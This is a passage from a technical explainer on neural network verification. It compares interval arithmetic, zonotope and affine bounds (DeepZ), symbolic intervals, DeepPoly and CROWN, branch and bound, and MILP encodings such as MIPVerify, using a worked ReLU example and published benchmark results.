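The first expression falls as k increases and the second rises, so the area is smallest at k = s. Since the width u - l is fixed, this choice also minimises the gap between the lines and therefore the new symbol's coefficient.

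Minimizing the area at each neuron doesn't guarantee the best bound at the output. The following table uses the same slope for both neurons of the running example.

| Slope | Area per neuron | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | [0, 4] |
| 0.25 | 6 | [-0.5, 3.5] |
| 0.5 | 4 | [-1, 3] |
| 0.75 | 6 | [-1.5, 4.5] |
| 1 | 8 | [-2, 6] |

A slope of 0 discards the dependence on z and reproduces the interval result. Slope 0 gives the best lower bound and slope 0.5 the best upper bound, so no single slope gives [0, 3]. Choosing the slopes to minimise the volume of the whole zonotope would account for later dependence, but Singh and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation. Their formula can process each neuron separately, in time proportional to the number of noise symbols.

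On a digit classifier with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ proved considerably more than AI2 and ran faster. On a network with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved robustness at radius 0.1 for 97% of the tested images, in an average of 133 seconds each. That larger network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify.

### Smooth activation functions

The recipe for other functions is the same: choose a line that approximates the function over [l, u], and add a noise symbol whose coefficient covers the largest error. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^-z), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is steepest at z = 0. DeepZ uses the smaller of its slopes at l and u as the slope s of the line. The sigmoid is at least this steep everywhere in between, so σ(z) - s·z never decreases as z goes from l to u. Its smallest value is therefore at l and its largest at u, which gives

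σ(z) = s·z + p + q·e_new

p = (σ(u) + σ(l) - s·(u + l))/2

q = (σ(u) - σ(l) - s·(u - l))/2

For z in [-1, 1], the slope is 0.197, p is 0.5 and q is 0.034, which gives the exact range, [0.269, 0.731]. DeepZ uses the smallest-area enclosure among those that give the exact range.

PyRAT instead uses the slope of the line between the ends of the curve, which is 0.231 here. The sigmoid departs from this line by at most 0.007, so the new coefficient is about a fifth as large. The range widens slightly, to [0.262, 0.738]. This enclosure keeps more information about how the output depends on z, which may matter more than the wider range if later layers cancel the shared part. With either enclosure, a sigmoid neuron adds a noise symbol whenever l and u differ, because the sigmoid has no straight section.

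For smooth functions, the error of a good affine enclosure falls with the square of the input's width. Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate the problem this solves with x·(10 - x). On [3, 5], the true range is [21, 25], but interval arithmetic gives [15, 35], five times the true width. On [3.9, 4.1] it is still five times too wide. In affine arithmetic, x = 4 + e1 on the larger interval, and the product is

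(4 + e1)·(6 - e1) = 24 + 2·e1 - e1²

Replacing e1² with a new symbol gives the range [21, 27], which is 1.5 times as wide as the true range. On the smaller interval, the product is 24 + 0.2·e1 - 0.01·e1², and the same replacement gives a range only 1.05 times as wide as the true one.

The ReLU doesn't have this advantage at its bend. For z in [-w, w], m is w/4, so halving the interval only halves the error. Smaller input boxes still help a ReLU network because they make more of its neurons stable.

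### The cost of noise symbols

The analysis of a ReLU network starts with one noise symbol per uncertain input and adds one for each unstable neuron. Every later affine form may have a coefficient for every symbol introduced so far. Lemesle and colleagues put the complexity of an operation on a layer at no less than the number of neurons times the number of symbols.

For example, a digit classifier with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, half of them unstable, has 784 + 4·512 = 2,832 noise symbols after the last ReLU. The affine forms for that layer contain about 2.9 million coefficients, which take up 23 megabytes in 64-bit arithmetic, while interval arithmetic needs 2,048 numbers. Affine arithmetic also has to multiply the weight matrix W by every column of G as well as by the centres. The fourth layer therefore requires 2,321 multiplications of W by a vector, compared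 with two for intervals.

The running time also grows with the size of the input region, because a larger region makes more neurons unstable. On one convolutional digit classifier with 34,688 hidden neurons, DeepZ's average time rose from 5 seconds at radius 0.1 to 7 seconds at 0.2 and 17 seconds at 0.3. Over the same radii, the share of images it could verify fell from 97% to 79% and then 37%.

A verifier can limit computation by replacing some symbols with fewer new ones, as long as the new zonotope contains the old one. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) describes two main ways to do this, boxing and absorption.

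Boxing encloses the surplus part of the zonotope in a box. For each quantity, the program adds up the absolute values of the surplus coefficients and makes the sum the coefficient of one new symbol that no other quantity shares. In a layer of 100 neurons, 500 surplus symbols become 100. Antoine Girard's 2005 method works this way. Other versions merge different symbols or use a rotated box that fits the surplus generators better.

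Absorption keeps enough generators to express any direction and lengthens them to cover the ones it removes. Suppose z1 = e1 + e2 + 0.2·e3 and z2 = e1 - e2 + 0.2·e3. Since e3 moves the pair (z1, z2) in the same direction as e1, the program can drop e3 and raise the coefficient of e1 to 1.2 without any loss. The difference z1 - z2 is still 2·e2, which lies in [-2, 2]. Boxing e3 would replace it with a separate symbol in each quantity, both with coefficient 0.2, and the difference would widen to [-2.4, 2.4].

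If e3 affected only z1, boxing would lose nothing, while absorption would lengthen both remaining generators by a tenth and widen the range of z2 as well. *RAZeR* therefore estimates the loss from each method and chooses between them for each surplus generator. In tests on models of physical systems, this gave tighter results than any single method in almost all cases and took 10% more computing time on average. The paper suggests neural network verification as an application but does not test it.

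Merging too many generators can make a zonotope much larger. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) measured this for networks that predict the next state of a physical system, with each output zonotope serving as the next input. When the limit rose from 20 generators per dimension to 200, the zonotope after 20 time steps shrank by about a factor of ten. Limits of 100 and 200 gave similar results, so most of the improvement required only part of the extra memory.

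### Symbolic interval propagation

Several verifiers use linear expressions without calling them affine forms. Symbolic interval propagation, the method of ReluVal and Neurify, stores two linear functions of the network's inputs for each neuron, a lower bound and an upper bound on its value. With the ReLU lines derived above, the bounds for y in the running example are x1 and x1 + 2, which again give [-1, 3].

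The two functions take little memory when the network has few inputs, because their length doesn't grow with the number of unstable neurons. However, they don't record which neuron caused the gap between them. Let h = ReLU(x) with x in [-1, 1], so that h lies between 0.5·x and 0.5·x + 0.5. Suppose that later layers compute 3h and 2h and then subtract them, with only stable neurons in between. The result is h, but combining the separate bounds gives

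3·(0.5·x) - 2·(0.5·x + 0.5) = 0.5·x - 1

as the lower function and 0.5·x + 1.5 as the upper one, with a range of [-1.5, 2]. The affine form for h is 0.5·x + 0.25 + 0.25·e. Subtracting twice this form from three times it returns the same form, with range [-0.5, 1].

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, describes a version that avoids this loss. Their verifier VeriNet and later releases of Neurify use it. Each neuron has one linear function of the inputs, calculated as if every earlier ReLU lay on its lower line. A matrix of errors records how much the neuron's value would change if a particular earlier ReLU lay on its upper line instead.

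VeriNet uses affine arithmetic in a different notation. It measures each ReLU's error from the lower line, with a factor t between 0 and 1, while an affine form measures it from midway between the lower and upper lines, with a factor e between -1 and 1. Substituting t = (1 + e)/2 converts one into the other. VeriNet and DeepZ also use the same two lines for an unstable ReLU, so their initial bounds for a ReLU network agree in exact arithmetic.

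They differ on the sigmoid, for which VeriNet's lines need not be parallel. Its upper line joins the ends of the curve if that line stays above the curve. Otherwise VeriNet uses the tangent at the midpoint of [l, u] or, if that tangent is not valid, a tangent that passes through the left end of the curve. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that this choice minimises the area between the line and the curve, although VeriNet approximates the tangent through the left end numerically.

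### Separate lower and upper bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN also give each neuron a lower and an upper linear bound, but express these in terms of the previous layer. According to *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025), DeepPoly stores a lower number, an upper number, a lower linear expression and an upper linear expression for each neuron. Lemesle and colleagues describe CROWN's representation as mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's.

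To find a neuron's upper bound, the program uses back-substitution. It starts with the neuron's upper expression and replaces each neuron in it with that neuron's upper expression if the coefficient is positive, or its lower expression if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain, then inserts each input's largest or smallest value by the same rule. The program combines terms before bounding them, so 3h - 2h first becomes h.

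DeepPoly uses the same upper line for an unstable ReLU as DeepZ, but its lower line is either 0 or z. Giving up parallel lines helps in the running example. The upper bound is

y ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

and choosing 0 as the lower line for both neurons gives y ≥ 0. The range is [0, 3], which affine arithmetic reached only by intersecting its result with the interval bound.

In other cases, parallel lines give tighter bounds. For y = ReLU(x) - 0.5·ReLU(x + 2) with x in [-2, 2], the second neuron is stable, so y = ReLU(x) - 0.5·x - 1, whose true range is [-1, 0]. In affine arithmetic, ReLU(x) = 0.5·x + 0.5 + 0.5·e, so the x terms cancel and the computed range is exact. DeepPoly's lower bound on y is -0.5·x - 1 if the lower line for ReLU(x) is 0, and 0.5·x - 1 if it is x. Either way, the minimum is -2. CROWN allows any slope from 0 to 1 for the lower line, and a slope of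 0.5 would give the exact lower bound here.

Back-substitution and affine arithmetic compute the same bounds when they use the same parallel lines. For each ReLU whose coefficient is positive, back-substitution adds the full gap 2m, while the affine calculation adds m for the centre and m for the noise symbol. Singh and colleagues observed this agreement in practice, finding that DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, an earlier method with linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times faster.

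| Method | Stored for each neuron | Range of y in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Two numbers | [0, 4] |
| DeepZ | A centre and a coefficient for each noise symbol | [-1, 3] |
| Neurify, with two functions | A lower and an upper function of the inputs | [-1, 3] |
| VeriNet | One function of the inputs and an error for each earlier unstable neuron | [-1, 3] |
| DeepPoly | Two numbers and two functions of the previous layer | [0, 3] |

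Published speed comparisons of DeepPoly and DeepZ conflict. The 2021 review reports that DeepPoly is generally faster and often strictly more precise. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly 8.08 times slower than DeepZ and 9.54 times slower than interval arithmetic on an MNIST network, in a test with 750,000 queries. DeepZ therefore took about 1.2 times as long as interval arithmetic.

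The amount of computation depends on the problem as well as the program. Zonotope analysis makes one pass through the network but must store a symbol for every uncertain input and unstable neuron. Back-substitution stores no such symbols, but it needs a separate pass back to the inputs for each new layer of unstable neurons. Zonotopes should therefore compare best with back-substitution on small input regions, where few neurons are unstable.

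## How does branch and bound turn loose bounds into a proof?

On the full square, interval arithmetic bounds the running example's output by 4 and affine arithmetic bounds it by 3. The true maximum is 2, so y does stay below 2.75, but neither bound is tight enough to prove it. Both bounds become tighter on smaller boxes, so a verifier can cut the square into pieces and prove the property on each one. Since the pieces cover the square, this proves the property on all of it.

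### The algorithm

To prove that y stays below a threshold T, the verifier keeps a list of boxes left to examine. The list starts with only the input region.

1. Take a box from the list.
2. Compute an upper bound U on y over this box.
3. If U is below T, discard the box, because the property holds everywhere in it.
4. Otherwise, run the network at one or more points in the box. If y reaches T at any of them, stop and report a counterexample.
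5. If no point violates the property, cut the box in two along one input and add both halves to the list. If the box is already at a set minimum width, put it aside as undecided instead.
6. Repeat until the list is empty.

If the list runs out and no box is undecided, the property holds on the whole region. A counterexample proves the property false, however many boxes remain. If some boxes are undecided, the answer is "unknown", because each of them may contain a counterexample that the test points missed, or its bound may be too loose. The property still holds on every discarded box, so even an unknown result narrows down where a violation could be.

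The minimum width guarantees that the program stops. Other programs limit the time or the number of splits. ReluVal, the verifier from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), reports a timeout after a preset number of iterations. Users can also let it continue after it finds a counterexample, to separate the safe parts of a region from the unsafe ones.

By default, ReluVal tests the midpoint of each box. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) uses the linear bounds to find more promising points. In the running example, y = 0 at the midpoint of the square. The affine bound y ≤ x1 + 2 is largest at x1 = 1, where y reaches its true maximum of 2.

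The order in which the verifier takes boxes from the list matters only when the property is false, because a good order finds a counterexample sooner. To prove a true property, the verifier has to process every box anyway. The boxes don't depend on each other, so many processors can share the work.

### The example with interval bounds

For a box with x1 in [a1, b1] and x2 in [a2, b2], the interval upper bound is

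U = ReLU(b1 + b2) + ReLU(b1 - a2)

If the box touches the edge x1 = 1, then b1 = 1 and this simplifies to

U = 2 + (b2 - a2)

The bound therefore exceeds the true maximum by the width of the box in x2. Halving the range of x2 once gives a bound of 3 on both halves, and halving it again gives 2.5 on each of the four slices. This proves that y stays below 2.75. The program has computed seven bounds, for the square, its two halves and the four slices.

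Cutting x1 wastes effort here. If the first cut is at x1 = 0, the left half has a bound of 2 and needs no further work, but the right half still has a bound of 4 and needs the same four slices of x2 as the whole square did. A program that always cuts the longest side, or x1 when the sides are equal, needs seven boxes for the proof and computes 13 bounds.

### The example with affine bounds

Affine arithmetic needs only one cut. On the right half, with x1 from 0 to 1, z1 and z2 both run from -1 to 2. The formulas for an unstable ReLU give a slope of s = 2/3 and an error of m = 1/3, so

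y = (4/3)·x1 + 2/3 + (1/3)·e3 + (1/3)·e4

The upper bound is 4/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. On the left half, z1 and z2 run from -2 to 1. The slope is 1/3, m is again 1/3, and

y = (2/3)·x1 + 2/3 + (1/3)·e3 + (1/3)·e4

Here x1 is at most 0, so the upper bound is 4/3. Both bounds are below 2.75, which completes the proof with two boxes. Cutting x2 at 0 instead would also work, because it gives a bound of 8/3 on both halves.

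The gap between the methods widens when the property is harder to prove. The table below gives the number of boxes in the final proof for thresholds closer to the true maximum of 2. The interval program cuts only x2, which is the best it can do by halving. The affine program cuts the longest side, or x1 when the sides are equal.

| Property | Interval bounds | Affine bounds |
|---|---|---|
| y < 2.75 | 4 | 2 |
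| y < 2.1 | 32 | 13 |
| y < 2.01 | 256 | 27 |
| y < 2.001 | 2,048 | 39 |

The interval program has to cut finely along the whole edge x1 = 1. The affine program soon reaches boxes in the middle of that edge where both neurons are stable, and there it gets the exact bound of 2. It only has to keep cutting near the corners (1, 1) and (1, -1), where one of the neurons is always unstable.

The table also shows how a minimum width can leave a true property undecided. Suppose the interval program cannot create boxes narrower than 0.01. For the property y < 2.01, it can cut x2 into 128 slices of width 0.0156, with a bound of 2.0156 on each. Another cut would be enough for a proof, but the slices would be only 0.0078 wide, so the program returns "unknown".

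### How fast the bounds converge

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* proves that interval bounds converge for any finite ReLU network. Let L be a number such that the output interval is never wider than L times the input box. If the program divides every input into N equal parts and combines the results, the output range is too wide by at most

2·L·w/N

where w is the width of the original box. The running example has L = 4 and w = 2, so the excess is at most 16/N. In fact it is 2/N.

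In exact arithmetic and with no minimum box width, branch and bound therefore eventually proves every property that is true by a positive margin. It can fail when the margin is zero. For example, the network's output never exceeds 2, but every box that touches the edge x1 = 1 has an interval bound above 2, so the program would keep splitting boxes forever. Affine bounds have the same problem at the two corners.

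Affine bounds converge faster because more neurons become stable as a box shrinks. Once all of them are stable, the network is linear on the box, and the affine bound is exact apart from rounding. Interval bounds remain loose even then. Halving such a box halves their excess width, but they are still too wide by the same factor.

This factor can be very large in deep networks. In the 20-layer linear network from the section on interval arithmetic, the interval radius was 1,024 times the true radius. Reducing the excess at each end to the size of the true radius would require splitting each of the two input ranges into 1,023 parts, which makes about a million boxes, whereas affine arithmetic gives the exact range without any splitting.

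Affine arithmetic loses this advantage while a neuron remains unstable, so its benefit depends on how much of the region lies away from where neurons change sign.

### Why many inputs are a problem

Dividing each of d inputs into N parts produces N^d boxes. Five inputs with ten parts each produce 100,000 boxes, which is feasible for a small network. Halving every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

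A program doesn't have to cut every input equally often, as the interval proof above shows. But if many inputs contribute a little to the excess, cutting a few of them hardly changes the bound. Zombori concludes that interval branch and bound is not feasible for neural networks, because the number of boxes grows too quickly and interval arithmetic overestimates the range on each box. This conclusion is too general, because the method can be feasible for networks with few inputs, especially with tighter bounds.

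This growth is probably unavoidable in the worst case. A brute-force method can list the regions on which the network is linear and find the maximum on each. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n neurons, there are at most roughly n^d regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this method is essentially optimal, even for two-layer networks. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. The result is about the worst case, so a good bound can still discard most of the input region early on easier problems.

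### Splitting a neuron's sign

A verifier can also split on the sign of an unstable neuron. It considers the inputs where z ≤ 0 separately from those where z ≥ 0. The neuron is stable in both cases and adds no error.

In the running example, splitting on z1 and then z2 gives three cases:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then y = ReLU(z2), which is at most 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then y = z1, which is at most 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

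This proves that y never exceeds 2, which repeatedly halving the input ranges could never do. After the split on z1 alone, the affine bound for z1 ≥ 0 is still 3, so the split on z2 is necessary.

Neuron splitting always ends, because a network has finitely many neurons. With n unstable neurons there are at most 2^n cases, and each is a linear program. This count doesn't depend on the number of inputs, which makes the method attractive for images.

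The drawback is that the cases are no longer boxes. The condition z1 ≥ 0 cuts the square along a diagonal, and a program that ignores this condition when it computes a bound can lose much of the benefit of splitting. Take f = x - 2·ReLU(x) for x in [-1, 1], which equals -|x| and is never positive. If x ≥ 0, then f = -x, but the maximum of -x over [-1, 1] is 1. To get a tighter bound, the program has to use the condition x ≥ 0, which lets it add x to the bound and get f ≤ -x + x = 0. PyRAT applies the same technique to constrained zonotopes. In a larger network, the program has to choose a multiple for every such condition or leave that to a linear programming solver.

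Cutting an input's range in half gives two smaller boxes, and the program can apply the same interval or affine calculation to each. The smaller boxes also give tighter bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a neuron's sign may do little to tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

### Choosing what to split

The simplest rule for splitting inputs is to cut the longest side of the box. ReluVal also accounts for how strongly each input affects the output. It works backwards through the network to bound the gradient, treating the slope of an unstable ReLU as an unknown between 0 and 1. It then cuts the input with the largest smear value, which is the width of the input's interval times the largest possible size of its gradient.

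The verifier's paper illustrates input cutting with a small steering network. Its inputs are a distance d in [4, 6] and an angle a in [1, 5], and its output is (2d + 3a) - (d + a), which must not exceed 20. The interval upper bound is 22. Since the output equals d + 2a, the smear values (slope times interval width) are 2 for d and 8 for a. Halving the interval for a lowers the bound to 20 and proves the property, while halving the interval for d only lowers it to 21.

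The rule can also select a poor input to split. In the running example, the gradient lies between 0 and 2 for x1 and between -1 and 1 for x2, so the rule selects x1. Splitting x1 works well with affine bounds but is useless with interval bounds, because the smear value measures how much an input can change the output, not how much it contributes to the excess.

A more direct rule is to try every possible cut. In BaBSB, a method from Bunel and colleagues, the program computes a quick bound for both halves of each cut and chooses the input whose worse half has the best bound. With interval bounds in the running example, the worse half has a bound of 4 after cutting x1 and 3 after cutting x2, so the rule correctly selects x2. However, it needs two bounds per input, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image, each time the program cuts a box.

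Their rule for neurons, BaBSR, avoids this computation by estimating the benefit of every split in a single backward pass. A neuron's score is mainly the gap between the two lines that enclose its ReLU, multiplied by the neuron's weight in the output bound, with another term for its bias. The score ignores how the split affects all other neurons, so it can be inaccurate when neurons in the same layer are closely related.

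### MILP and SMT solvers as branch and bound

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifiers from different research fields follow the same procedure. The paper describes a verifier by three choices: which subproblem it takes next, how it splits a subproblem, and how it computes bounds. The paper's version of the procedure minimizes instead of maximizing, so it discards subproblems whose lower bound is above zero.

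The framework covers SMT solvers, which search through combinations of logical cases and check whether the constraints in each can be satisfied. The verifiers Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, are examples. The framework also covers MILP solvers, where fixing a 0-or-1 variable decides the sign of a neuron and dropping the remaining integer restrictions leaves a linear program that gives a bound.

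| Verifier | What it splits | How it chooses | How it computes bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | Inputs | Gradient and width | Symbolic intervals |
| Neurify | Neurons | Gradient | Linear program |
| Reluplex | Neurons | Those it has had to correct most often | Linear program with each unstable ReLU's output at most u |
| Planet | Neurons | No priority | Linear program with each unstable ReLU below the line joining its ends |
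| MILP solver | Neurons | The solver's own rules | LP relaxation |

In the running example, Reluplex's constraints allow y to reach 4, while Planet's give the tighter bound of 3. Describing both verifiers as branch and bound, although neither was designed that way, lets researchers swap their parts and measure what each part contributes.

### Which parts matter most

In 2020, Bunel and colleagues ran each verifier on one processor core with 20 gigabytes of memory, usually for up to two hours per property. Their own methods used Planet's linear constraints with Gurobi, a commercial solver. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, which may be slower, so part of the difference in speed may come from the solver.

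One set of tests used aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS) networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Reluplex solved 149 of 188 properties (79.26%) with a limit of two hours per property. BaBSB solved 185 (98.40%) with a limit of one hour, and it matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

They found two main reasons for the improvement:

- **Better splits.** BaBSB examined about a tenth as many boxes as an otherwise identical method that always cut the longest side.
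- **Fresh bounds.** Planet computes bounds for its neurons once and keeps them. A version that split neurons in the same way but recomputed all bounds after every split solved far more properties.

Whether the program split inputs or neurons made little difference on these networks. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per subproblem on average, compared with 0.017 seconds for the MILP solver and 0.0015 seconds for Planet, but it needed far fewer subproblems.

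The ranking of the methods changed on image classifiers. Bunel and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 4,804 neurons, on which solving one linear program took more than two seconds, and a smaller version with 1,226 neurons, which took 0.17 seconds. They first selected easy properties that the MILP solver could decide within 100 seconds. Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and the neuron-splitting method that recomputed all its bounds solved none of these within that time. BaBSB solved some, but far fewer than the MILP solver.

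BaBSR did best overall. It uses bounds that are faster to compute for the hidden neurons and solves a linear program only for the output. On the larger classifier, it outperformed the MILP solver across all 1,000 properties. On the smaller one, it was faster on easy properties, but the MILP solver did slightly better on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates become unreliable after many splits. This weakness would not show up on the larger network, because BaBSR had time for far fewer splits there.

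Another experiment used 81 small networks built so that their neurons depended closely on each other. The MILP solver did best on these and input splitting did worst, even though the networks had at most 25 inputs. Having few inputs therefore doesn't guarantee that input splitting works well.

Separate tests used only 27 networks and varied one feature at a time. More inputs, wider layers and smaller margins each made properties harder for almost all methods. The table for the running example shows the same effect for smaller margins.

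The comparison measured speed rather than rigour, since the methods relied on floating-point solvers. A direct encoding of the network in Gurobi returned several false counterexamples, and Reluplex reported violations of some properties that were true by design. Unlike a false proof, these errors show up when the network is run on the reported inputs.

### Other activation functions

Branch and bound also works on networks without ReLUs. Cutting inputs works with any activation function that the program can bound. Splitting neurons is less straightforward, because a function such as the sigmoid isn't linear on either side of zero. Halving the sigmoid's input range still cuts the error of an affine enclosure to about a quarter, but no finite number of splits removes the error entirely.

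*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a method for such networks. GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN and uses multiples of the splitting conditions to tighten the bounds, as in the example with f above.

The program has to choose where to split a neuron's range as well as which neuron to split. The middle of the range is often a poor choice, because a curve may be almost straight over one half and bend sharply in the other. GenBaB looks for the point that minimises the total area between the lower and upper bounding lines on both sides of the split. It calculates good points for many possible ranges in advance and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and about 12 minutes for larger architectures, but this is needed only once per network.

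To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the output bound each split would give. BaBSR's score leaves out some of the linear terms that connect a neuron to the inputs. GenBaB accounts for them by substituting a linear bound on the neuron, saved from the initial analysis, which gives a complete estimate without another pass through the earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues tested networks that classify small colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They removed images that a simple bound could verify and images for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the rest for each network. The table shows how many of 100 images the program verified, with a limit of five minutes per image, for networks with four layers of 100 neurons. GeLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU.

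| Activation | No splitting | BaBSR's rule, split in the middle | GenBaB's rule, split in the middle | Full GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the right neuron to split. Better splitting points helped noticeably with sine and GeLU but hardly at all with sigmoid and tanh. The benefit also shrank when the initial bounds were very loose. On one nine-layer sigmoid digit classifier, splitting verified no additional images.

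The same method can split the inputs of multiplications and divisions, which occur in vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. On four of these networks, GenBaB verified 49 to 72 images each, compared with 1 to 11 without splitting. Most of this gain came from splitting the networks' ReLUs. Splitting only the ReLUs verified 47 to 70 images, and splitting the other operations as well added one or two per network.

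Shi and colleagues also verified a network that plans the output of electric power plants. The property they checked includes the physical equations of the grid. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems. GenBaB proved the other 22, compared with 16 without splitting and 21 when it split only the ReLUs.

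## How tight are these bounds compared with a MILP encoding?

For the running example, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4 and affine arithmetic gives 3, while the true maximum is 2. A MILP solver can find the true maximum because its constraints describe the network exactly.

### Encoding a ReLU

The weighted sums in a network are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. Let x = ReLU(z) be the output of an unstable neuron, with z between l < 0 and u > 0. The encoding adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

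- x ≥ z
- x ≥ 0
- x ≤ z - l·(1 - a)
- x ≤ u·a

If a = 0, the last constraint becomes x ≤ 0. Together with x ≥ 0, this gives x = 0, so x ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The third constraint becomes x ≤ z - l, which holds because x = 0 and z ≥ l.

If a = 1, the third constraint becomes x ≤ z. Together with x ≥ z, this gives x = z, and x ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The last constraint becomes x ≤ u, which always holds because z is at most u.

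So a shows whether z is positive or negative. When z is 0, a can take either value, and both give x = 0. For each input, the constraints allow only one value per neuron, so their solutions are exactly the calculations the network can perform. Maximising and minimising y over these solutions gives its true range, provided the solver runs to completion without errors.

In the running example, let x3 = ReLU(z1) and x4 = ReLU(z2), with binary variables a1 and a2. The four combinations of a1 and a2 correspond to the four sign combinations listed earlier, and the solver computes the range [0, 2].

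A similar encoding handles the maximum of several values, which is needed when a classifier's property compares the correct class's score with the highest of the others. Each value has a binary variable, exactly one of these variables must be 1, and the constraints make the maximum equal to the value whose variable is 1. The encoding can omit a value whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound.

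### Why l and u must be valid

The constants l and u appear in the constraints, so the verifier has to compute them before the solver can start. The interval [l, u] must contain every value z can take, but l and u don't have to be the true minimum and maximum of z.

Suppose a faulty calculation gave u = 0.9 for both neurons of the running example, where the correct value is 2. The constraint x ≤ u·a would then exclude every input for which z1 or z2 is above 0.9, including the whole edge x1 = 1, where z1 + z2 = 2. The solver would report a maximum of 1.8 and give a false proof that y stays below 1.95, even though every step after the faulty calculation was correct. A value of l that is too high excludes inputs in the same way.

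Valid but loose bounds don't change the MILP's solutions, but they slow the solver down because its branch and bound search uses the LP relaxation to discard cases. With l = -100 and u = 100 for both neurons, the true maximum is still 2, but the LP relaxation gives an upper bound of 101 instead of 3.

Tighter bounds also prove more neurons stable. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, since its output x is either always 0 or always equal to its input z. Each binary variable removed can halve the number of cases.

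### How MIPVerify finds l and u

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presented MIPVerify, a verifier that computes these bounds layer by layer. It starts with interval arithmetic, which is fast. If the interval for z doesn't contain both positive and negative values, the neuron is stable and MIPVerify moves on. For the remaining neurons only, it solves linear programs that minimise and maximise z over the part of the network already encoded. It never needs these linear programs in the first layer, because interval arithmetic is exact there.

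A third stage keeps the binary variables and solves a MILP for each bound. If the solver finishes, it finds the true minimum or maximum of z, but the time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver can also stop early, because the best bound it has proved by then is still valid. They used only intervals and linear programs in their experiments. The later software, MIPVerify, offers all three stages. Its documentation page *Single Image* lists MILP as the default, with a default time limit of 20 seconds per solve for Gurobi and HiGHS.

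MIPVerify's *Core Operations* explains that if the solver runs out of time, the program keeps the better of the solver's bound and the interval bound. If the solver finishes with a bound worse than the interval bound, the program stops with an error, because this cannot happen in exact arithmetic.

Zombori notes that intervals work better in this scheme than alone. Once a solver has tightened the bounds on one layer, interval arithmetic only has to carry them through the next layer, where it can determine the sign of most neurons with little computation.

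To measure the effect of these steps, Tjeng and colleagues switched off one feature at a time on a digit classifier with 4,804 neurons and a radius of 0.1. The table gives the average time per image in seconds.

| Version | Finding bounds | Solving the MILP | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs without intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Bounds that cover all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
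| Bounds of equal size, -M and M | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

In the third row, the program spent another 3,593 seconds at the start computing one set of bounds for all possible images, which it then reused. These bounds were valid for every test but much looser than bounds for the small region around one image.

The last row replaces l and u with -M and M, where M is the larger of -l and u. Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers that Tjeng and colleagues discuss used this simpler form. It loosens the LP relaxation most when a neuron is nearly stable. For l = -0.1 and u = 2, the relaxation allows pairs (z, x) in a triangle of area 0.1, but replacing the bounds with -2 and 2 increases the area to 2.

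With the full method, the solver settled over 95% of the images without splitting on any binary variable. This classifier was trained with a method that favours tight linear bounds, and it had only 121 possibly unstable neurons on average. A classifier with the same architecture but adversarial training had 546 and took 136 seconds per image.

### The LP relaxation

The LP relaxation lets a take any value from 0 to 1. Multiplying x ≤ z - l·(1 - a) by u and x ≤ u·a by -l and adding the results makes the terms with a cancel, which leaves

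(u - l)·x ≤ u·(z - l)

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) that DeepZ and DeepPoly also use as their upper bound. Together with x ≥ 0 and x ≥ z, it bounds a triangle containing the graph of the ReLU. Its area is -l·u/2, half that of DeepZ's parallelogram. No smaller convex region contains the graph over [l, u], so no convex relaxation based only on this range of z can be tighter. Planet used the same triangle.

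In the running example, the two upper lines give y ≤ x1 + 2, so the upper bound is 3. The relaxation reaches this bound at, for example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, with x3 = x4 = 1.5 and a1 = a2 = 0.75. For this input, both neurons in the network output 1. The lower bound is 0 because x3 and x4 cannot be negative.

The next table compares the four methods on y and on y - 0.5·x1. A ReLU network can compute the second quantity by carrying x1 forward through a stable neuron.

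| Method | Range of y | Range of y - 0.5·x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0, 4] | [-0.5, 4.5] |
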